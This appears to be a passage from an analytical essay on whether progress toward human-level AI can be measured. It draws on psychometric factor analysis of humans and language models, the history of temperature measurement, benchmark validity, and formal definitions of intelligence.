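Suppose one person's vocabulary and reasoning both have a limit of 10, and M is 0.2 in both directions. Each ability settles at 12.5. For a second person whose vocabulary limit is 20, vocabulary settles at 22.9 and reasoning at 14.6. The second person reasons better only because of a larger vocabulary. Across many people, the two abilities will correlate even if their limits are unrelated.

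With four abilities that all help each other equally, an M of about 0.118 makes every correlation 0.33, the same as in the overlap example. A table full of 0.33s could therefore come from one common cause, from overlapping processes or from abilities that help each other, and nobody can tell which from the table alone. Van der Maas and colleagues show that this is true whenever all the loadings are equal and all the interactions are equal.

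Choosing between the explanations requires other kinds of evidence, and that evidence is mixed so far. Critics of the overlap idea point out that brain damage sometimes destroys one very specific ability. Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism on the grounds that g is stable from about age three, when abilities would have had little time to help each other. Supporters have answered both objections, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that all three explanations may be partly right. They also say that a century of research on g has produced no consensus on where it comes from.

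The answer could matter a great deal for a machine that lacks one ability, such as a working long-term memory. Adding that memory might improve many other skills if abilities help each other, as in mutualism, but would improve nothing else if a common cause produces all the abilities.

### The dispute over CHC theory

CHC theory combines two older models of intelligence that differ over g, the general factor. Raymond Cattell and John Horn described separate broad abilities, and Horn rejected g. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores and put g at the top of his hierarchy of abilities.

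Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom criticised the combined theory in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019). When independent researchers reanalysed commercial intelligence tests, they often found fewer broad abilities than the publishers claimed, and the general factor, g, accounted for most of the reliable differences between people. That leaves little for the separate ability scores to measure, although school psychologists use them to diagnose learning problems. Other critics add that the theory explains little, makes few testable predictions and depends too heavily on one commercial test.

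Proponents such as Kevin McGrew and Joel Schneider treat CHC theory as a working classification that they expect to revise. They point out that similar broad abilities keep appearing in different tests and samples. By 2018, their revisions had expanded the list to about 16 broad abilities, compared with the ten in the AGI score.

The broad abilities correlate with each other at roughly 0.6, and both sides can cite this as evidence. Two abilities that correlate at 0.6 share 36% of their variance, which is enough for one to be a fairly good guide to the other but not enough to treat them as the same ability.

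The criticism is weaker when applied to machines, because a general score would poorly predict abilities as uneven as GPT-5's. The bigger problem for the AGI score is that CHC theory, even in its defenders' version, does not specify how much each ability should count toward being intelligent.

### What researchers know about the mechanism

In 1973 Allen Newell, who had co-written some of the first AI programs, complained that psychology experiments weren't adding up to a theory. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he described how psychologists discovered an effect and then designed experiments to decide between two options, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. He admired many of the experiments but doubted that answering dozens of either-or questions would ever explain how a whole mind works. He wanted complete models that could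 do a complex task such as chess, or one model that could do many different tasks.

Researchers have since learned a lot about some parts of intelligence, especially memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from an epilepsy patient named Henry Molaison. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could still hold a conversation, and he got better at tracing a star in a mirror with practice, although he didn't remember practising. The brain evidently stores skills and events in different ways. In 2012, scientists marked the cells that were active in a mouse's hippocampus while it learned to fear a cage. They later made the mouse freeze in a different cage by switching those cells on with light. But nobody can read a person's memories from the connections in their brain, or fully explain how people add new facts for decades without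 overwriting old ones.

Learning depends at least partly on changes in the strength of connections between brain cells. Some cells that release dopamine signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected. Researchers know less about how the brain uses this information. When a tennis player misses a shot, a vast number of connections contributed to the mistake, and it isn't clear how the brain finds the ones to change.

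Reasoning is even harder to explain. Difficult problems reliably activate a network of areas at the front and towards the back of the brain, and damage to the frontal lobes often makes planning harder. Psychologists have also learned when people reason badly. For example, many people fail a logic puzzle about letters and numbers but solve the same puzzle when it is about catching underage drinkers. Psychologists still disagree about whether people mainly apply logical rules, imagine possible situations or estimate probabilities.

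Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would explain how a system works, given plenty of data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied those methods to a simulation of a simple 1970s chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong. They could record everything the chip did, and engineers already knew how it worked.

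One method was to disable the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong from working. Each of these performs a simple operation that the game happens to need, and isn't specific to Donkey Kong. The methods found real patterns but didn't show how the chip processes information. They may work better on a brain, which is very different from a chip. But if they can miss a known explanation even with complete data, it isn't surprising that they haven't yet explained reasoning.

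In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues came close to one of Newell's wishes with Centaur, a single model of human behaviour in many tasks. They trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. But Centaur is a huge neural network that nobody fully understands, so its accurate predictions don't explain the behaviour. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still described many debates in human cognitive science as unsettled.

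### A general factor in language models

Researchers have also found a general factor by applying factor analysis to the test scores of language models instead of people. Ilić and Gignac used the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used public scores for 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, had complete results on five well-known tests for only 19 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of recent models, some of which are the same model with different settings.

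| Source | Test-takers | Tests | Share of differences from the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Typical human studies | – | – | 40–50% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the factor is clearly stronger in models than in people. Zhu's tests included GDPval and three others meant to resemble paid work. These four tests didn't form a separate factor, and models' averages on the remaining tests predicted 77% of the differences in their scores on a work test Zhu had held back.

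The more detailed CHC model of human abilities fitted less well. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four CHC abilities, but the four-ability model gave impossible results, including negative variances. They found a general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading. This doesn't decisively refute the CHC model, because reading and knowledge are hard to separate in people too. The tests also left out visual processing, short-term memory and speed.

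### Why the factor may not be the same ability

Part of the difference in strength comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so chance affects its scores less. The 12 tests given to the models had a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error. Ilić and Gignac estimate that parts of a human IQ test have a reliability of about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for random error raises the average human correlation from about 0.48 to 0.61, but the models' correlation only from 0.73 to 0.75. The lower reliability of human tests therefore explains a little under half of the gap.

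Krakauer's deeper objection is that models aren't a natural population. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same text as their competitors use, and know which tests it will face. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size all correlate because all three increase with age. Test scores across several generations of models could correlate for a similar reason.

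To check this, Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates account for some of it but not most. In Zhu's data, a similar correction lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop. Ryan Kearns corrected for model size instead, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is about the human average, but probably by coincidence, since the human scores had not been corrected for anything like model size.

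The number of factors also depends on the method. An earlier analysis of 29 models found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight among 60 models, using a looser rule for what counts as a factor. It describes the comparison with human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues that the strong general factor in other studies could also mean that the tests are too similar.

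Krakauer thinks the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the second group had only four models, and Zhu still found a dominant factor in 2026 with a much larger sample. Krakauer also removed the general factor from five tests and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but removing the factor would produce an average close to that anyway. The five tests contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's leftover scores must then add up to about zero, so if they vary by similar amounts across the tests, their average correlation must be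 about −0.25.

Even a perfect match between the human factor and the AI factor wouldn't show that AI was near human level. Factor analysis subtracts the average score on each test before calculating correlations, so adding 30 points to every model's arithmetic score wouldn't change the results. Krakauer converts the factor into a scale from 0 to 100, on which GPT-4 scores 58, but 100 is the score of the best models in his sample, such as OpenAI's o1-preview. If every model scored zero for storing new memories, the analysis would leave that ability out because the scores wouldn't differ.

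Psychologists and AI researchers therefore mean different things by "general". In psychology, general intelligence exists in people at every level of ability, because it refers to the way their scores on different tests vary together. Gignac has proposed using "AGI" in the same way, which would mean quite weak models could have it. For most AI researchers, AGI is a level a system has to reach, and no pattern of correlations can show how far below that level today's systems are.

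## Whether progress can be judged without a theory of intelligence

Psychologists can't yet explain how a brain produces general intelligence, and some critics conclude that nobody can say how close AI has come to it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. How far AI still has to go depends on what human-level intelligence requires.
2. Nobody knows what human-level intelligence requires.
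3. Therefore, nobody knows what fraction of the distance AI has covered.

If the argument is sound, it disposes of Brockman's 70 to 80% and the more careful 57% of Hendrycks and colleagues alike.

### The missing explanation

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computation, holds an extreme version of this view. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that research on AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He still believed AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object, including a brain.

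Deutsch thinks people differ from apes in their ability to create new explanations by making guesses and criticising them, an account of knowledge he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Nobody knows how to write a program that does this, and he thinks the obstacle is philosophical, so faster computers and better brain scans won't remove it. His full essay, which *Aeon Magazine* published as "Creative Blocks", compares building an AGI without first understanding how it works to hoping that a skyscraper will take off once it has enough floors. He was also unimpressed when IBM's Watson won a television quiz. ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) quotes his view that making programs better at their present tasks, "no matter by how much", won't produce AGI.

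Deutsch also thinks a single idea might be all that is missing, because the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees are so small. If he is right, the fraction covered would stay at zero until somebody had the idea, and jump to nearly 100% soon afterwards.

I find the genetic argument weak. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters, which leaves room for more than one idea. Those differences also turn an ape's brain into a human one. AI researchers don't have a working ape brain to start from, so they may also need much of what the two species share.

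A bigger problem with "no progress whatever" is that zero is an estimate of the fraction covered, just as 80% is. Without knowing what AGI requires, nobody can know that today's systems lack nearly all of it. Deutsch can defend his estimate only because he has a partial theory, that creating explanations is the essential ability and that present methods don't lead to it. Someone who doesn't share his theory has to treat the fraction as unknown, and it could be large.

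Recent AI proofs that solve open mathematical problems are at least a hard case for his view. A system that finds a new proof has to produce candidates and reject the bad ones, which looks something like guessing and criticising. He could reply that proving a statement people had already written down is different from explaining something nobody had understood.

### A problem with no halfway point

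In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) gives a newer version of the argument. He mentions Thompson's countdown, then at 88%, and sees little justification for such estimates. A chess program has a list of legal moves and can check whether it has won, but nobody has a list of the steps that lead to general intelligence or a way to tell whether the latest step helped.

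He compares this to puzzles that people solve by a sudden insight. One uses a chequered board of 64 squares with two opposite corners, both red, cut off. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares.

A program could try the millions of possible arrangements one by one. But no arrangement works, because every domino covers one red square and one black square, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Someone who sees this has solved the problem and can also answer the question for a much larger board.

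Suppose the program has checked 3 million of 12 million arrangements. It is 25% of the way through, and this percentage is accurate for its method. But the percentage is useless for predicting when anyone will solve the puzzle, because a person might notice the colours in the next minute. Any such fraction is relative to a method, and nobody knows which method will produce human-level AI.

Roitblat adds that people do the difficult parts of AI's work. They choose the network's design, the training data, the problems and the measures of success, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. Machines have begun to do some of those jobs since he wrote this in February 2025. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research by August 2026.

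Other researchers accept the difficulty but still try to measure progress. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares language models to the steam engine, which also arrived before the science that explained it. It says we don't understand the models well enough to know their limits, and looks for ways to start probing them. Burnell and colleagues say that unclear ideas about how to measure general intelligence make it hard to know how close we are to it, and propose their ten faculties. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) makes a similar complaint, but about the lack of a precise definition of intelligence rather than the lack of an explanation of the brain.

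That difference exposes an ambiguity in the argument. "What human-level intelligence requires" can mean what a system must be able to do or what it must contain in order to do it. To place AI and people on a scale of ability, testers need to know which abilities count and how well people perform, but not how the brain works. Estimating how much research remains does require some idea of what a system must contain. The argument is therefore much stronger against forecasts of the remaining work than against measurements of present ability.

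### Measuring temperature before anyone understood it

People measured temperature for more than two centuries before they had a good theory of it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes this in his book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU course notes of the same title summarise the book.

People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. Feeling is unreliable. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A tube of liquid whose level rises with warmth doesn't have this problem. People trusted these tubes because the readings usually matched what they felt, and then used the readings to correct their senses. Hasok Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge starts from an imperfect earlier one and improves on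 it. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he describes the foundation of science as provisional and says, "We start from where we stand."

A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, things that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear. Even the boiling point of water varied. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at about 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. After Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, the water boiled at 112.2°C.

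The steam above boiling water has a steadier temperature than the water itself, and in the 1770s Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam to set the fixed point on thermometers. About a century later, John Aitken found that steam condenses at a steady temperature only because ordinary air is full of dust. Until then, instrument makers had relied on a good fixed point without knowing why the temperature stayed steady.

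Then there was the space between the fixed points. NYU's notes on a later chapter compare thermometers filled with three liquids, all set to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A pan of water that is 50% of the way from freezing to boiling on a mercury thermometer is 44% of the way on an alcohol thermometer and 26% on one filled with water. All three give the same answer about which of two pans is hotter. To find out which percentage is right, you would have to compare the readings with the true temperature, which nobody can measure without a thermometer.

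De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts, calculated what the temperature of each mixture should be, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, didn't accept that assumption.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked the simpler question of whether thermometers of the same kind agree with each other, which he could test with almost no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C, even when Regnault filled them to different densities.

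The test could rule out an inconsistent thermometer, but passing it didn't prove a thermometer right, because two kinds could both pass and still disagree with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that the modern answer comes from theory, which relates the behaviour of an ideal gas linearly to absolute temperature. But physicists had needed decent thermometers to develop that theory.

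Lacking a theory of intelligence doesn't rule out measuring progress. But thermometers made without a theory of temperature mostly gave an order and a rough scale, and it took much longer to get a reliable fraction.

### How far AI's thermometers have come

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, uses Chang's history of temperature measurement to judge AI's measures. AI tests are something like the early tubes of liquid that could rank temperatures but had no numerical scale. Different tests put models in broadly the same order, and that order mostly matches what users notice. AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists because they can reset a model and test it again.

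Good fixed points are scarce. Human performance is the obvious candidate, but healthy people differ much more in mathematics than in body temperature, which some early thermometers used as a fixed point. The boiling point of water did not have to be measured again whenever thermometers improved, but Romero and colleagues point out that a human baseline loses most of its use when a harder test replaces the one it came from.

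AI tests have only partly passed Regnault's check. Repeating a test under the same conditions often gives much the same result, but small changes in the setup can matter as much as the kind of glass did for thermometers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on one set of games, depending on the software that connected it to the games. Perrier wants a measurement theory for AI to specify which changes should not affect what a result means. Nobody has settled whether changing the software is one of them.

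Measures of AI progress disagree more about the size of the steps than mercury and alcohol thermometers did. On METR's scale, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. Measured in minutes, that step is larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5, a result the essay treats as absurd. Measured in doublings, the step is 1.3. Epoch's index looks much more like the measurement in doublings than the one in minutes.

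METR and Epoch use different methods, and both find that progress sped up in 2024. The essay suggests that both results have the same distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real speedup. Newer tests contain more problems with many steps, and such problems exaggerate small improvements. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%. On a one-step test, its score rises by 5 points. On a test where 20 steps must all go right, its score rises from 12% to 36%. If testers switch from short problems to long ones halfway through a period of steady progress, progress will appear to speed up.

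Some evidence suggests that the apparent acceleration may come from the newer tests. Tests released from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and one index component that separates them less sharply showed no acceleration. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive. Progress could also have sped up at the same time as the new tests appeared.

A model's time horizon on METR's measure can fall when its record improves. If you change the records so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A water thermometer has a similar defect near freezing, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C. This makes water a bad choice of liquid, but it doesn't show that temperature can't be measured.

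I am more worried that general ability may not be a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be. Regnault's test assumes that a real property has a single value in a given situation. A model that is excellent at proofs but has no lasting memory may not have a single level of general ability that even a well-made instrument could measure.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. A written driving exam measures knowledge of traffic rules fairly well, but someone could get full marks without being able to park a car.

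*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that if a benchmark for "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, and it gives test designers a checklist. Melanie Mitchell gave a keynote on the same subject at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which she summarises in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She thinks benchmark scores rarely predict what models can do in the real world. Researchers usually report accuracy but much less often check whether a model gives the same answer twice or how it found the answer.

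Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, because he was reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

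Mitchell's group looked for something similar in AI. They gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a set of simple grid puzzles and asked them to solve each one and state the rule. When the models' solutions were right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time. People did so about 90% of the time. If a model and a person each solved 80% of the puzzles, their scores would be equal, but the model would have solved the puzzle and stated the intended rule for 56% of them, and the person for 72%. (The rule a model states may not be the one it used, and the same goes for people.) These models are old, so the 70% isn't a good guide to the systems of late 2026, but the experiment is still a good example of a check that an ordinary score leaves out.

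Roitblat argues that, as a matter of logic, you can't infer a general ability from a passed test, because a trick that works only on that test would also produce a pass. That is correct, but passes on several tests can still make a general ability more likely. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a system has a general ability. A system that has it would pass an unfamiliar test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 40% of the time. After five passes on unrelated tests, the probability of a general ability is 78%. If the same trick works on all five tests, the five passes count as only one, and the probability is 18%. Most of the dispute about AI scores is about how unrelated the tests are.

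Human tests may also measure something different when a machine takes them. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises a student's score on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, by 115 points, and a language model may have trained on far more practice material than any student could read. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) notes that test designers calibrated these tests on particular human populations, and nobody has shown that they measure the same thing in AI.

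Following that paper's advice would probably produce better tests of AI, but it could also leave the fraction without an end point, because a scale that works only for machines has no human level on it. Calculating the fraction requires a test that is valid for both humans and machines, which is harder to make than a test for either alone.

### A formula for intelligence in general

If the lack of a theory is the problem, one solution is to write a theory that covers people and machines alike. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) tries to do this. In words, an agent's intelligence is how well it achieves goals across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. In symbols:

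$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and E is the set of all computable environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

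This definition doesn't refer to people, brains or language, so it would apply equally to a bee, a thermostat and a language model. It also ranks simple learning programs sensibly. It grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score.

Nobody can calculate the measure, however, because there are infinitely many environments and K, like the program lengths in Chollet's formula, can't be computed in general. Legg and Veness approximated it by testing simple agents on a random sample of environments, but they still had to choose a programming language to generate the environments.

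The choice of language affects the result, because the length of a program depends on it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent P earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent Q does the reverse.

| Language | Bits for the maze | Bits for the card game | More intelligent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | P, about 9 to 1 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | Q, about 9 to 1 |

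Mathematicians call the chosen language the reference machine. Switching languages provably changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. That change is small relative to the length of a very long program, but short programs have most of the total weight, and a translator of only 100 bits allows the weights to change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

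*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simplicity, which Legg and Hutter base on Occam's razor. If a drug trial loses contact with a fifth of its patients, the simplest assumption is that the drug worked as well for them as for the others. The assumption's simplicity is not evidence that it is true, and a doctor who relies on it could be badly wrong.

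The formula also doesn't specify a human level, and no one has calculated where a person would fall on its scale. The top of the scale is AIXI, which nobody can build. So even an exact definition of intelligence doesn't automatically provide the fraction of the distance covered.

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, uses ideas from physics to define intelligence as making rare but possible outcomes more likely. For example, logs almost never drift together into a seaworthy boat, but a boat-builder makes that outcome common. He says this definition puts passive matter, feedback controllers, language models and people on one universal scale. His proposal would need to pass a test like Regnault's, in which different researchers measure the same system in different ways and get the same number.

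### Building without understanding

Many people answer the whole argument by saying that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to create it. Evolution produced human intelligence without one. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the basic theory of heat engines.

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" applies this to AI. Researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, but in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, the more general methods of search and learning eventually worked better by using more computation. If Sutton is right, it would be a mistake to wait for a theory of the mind before building a mind.

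This casts doubt on Deutsch's claim that a philosophical breakthrough has to come first, at least as a general rule about technology. But even if people can build something without a theory of it, they may not be able to tell how far off it is. Roitblat quotes an analogy from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which a person searching for a diamond in a huge dark room can grope around on the floor or look for a light switch. Someone who never finds the switch might still find the diamond within the next minute, but until then they have no idea whether they are close.

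The history of steam engines shows that the missing theory would supply the fraction's denominator, the total distance to be covered. Engineers compared engines by how much water each could lift with a bushel of coal, an excellent measure with a real zero. They could tell how much engines had improved, but not how much improvement was left. Carnot later showed that the temperatures of the hot and cold parts limit the efficiency of any heat engine. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is about 19%. An engine that turned 3% of its heat into work had therefore come about 16% of the way to the limit, but engineers in 1712 couldn't have calculated this without Carnot's theory.

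AI researchers can find human-level ability by testing people, as Burnell and colleagues propose, because it isn't a theoretical limit like absolute zero. But like physicists, they can't judge the remaining work from the percentage of the distance covered. Physicists have cooled matter to within a billionth of a degree of absolute zero, more than 99.9999999% of the way down from room temperature, yet according to the laws of thermodynamics, no finite series of steps can cover the rest. A thermometer can measure the percentage correctly, but physicists need the theory to explain why they can't reach the end.

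### The claim that AI is already there

If behaviour is enough to judge intelligence, AI may already have reached human level. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it has. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

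As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains, they judge AI the way we judge other people, by looking at increasingly demanding evidence rather than relying on a single decisive test. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any human would qualify. They think leading language models have reached the first two levels.

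This argument is serious and answers some common objections well. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories gets zero for memory storage on the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues. Henry Molaison couldn't form lasting memories of events after his operation either, but few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. Like a language model, he could still use most of what he had learned before.

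But he couldn't have held most jobs without constant help, so the same comparison counts against AI if AGI is defined economically. Chollet's objection to tests of skill also applies. A model's olympiad medal is evidence that it can solve such problems, but weaker evidence that it could quickly learn something else.

Chen and colleagues can reply that we call people intelligent without examining their brains. We can do this because we already know that other people have brains much like ours, so we have good reason to expect their abilities to carry over from one situation to another in familiar ways. With a machine, we have to test whether they do. The *Nature* commentary appeared in February 2026, a month before the release of ARC-AGI-3, on which leading models at first scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores in September remove one objection but also suggest that something important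 was still missing in February.

After watching the same system solve the same problems, Deutsch could report 0% progress and Chen's group 100%. They disagree partly about what machines can do but mostly about what counts as general intelligence, which better measurements of B won't settle. An AI system that learned an unfamiliar job over six months as well as a new employee does would reduce the disagreement considerably, because it would meet a demand that many critics made in advance.
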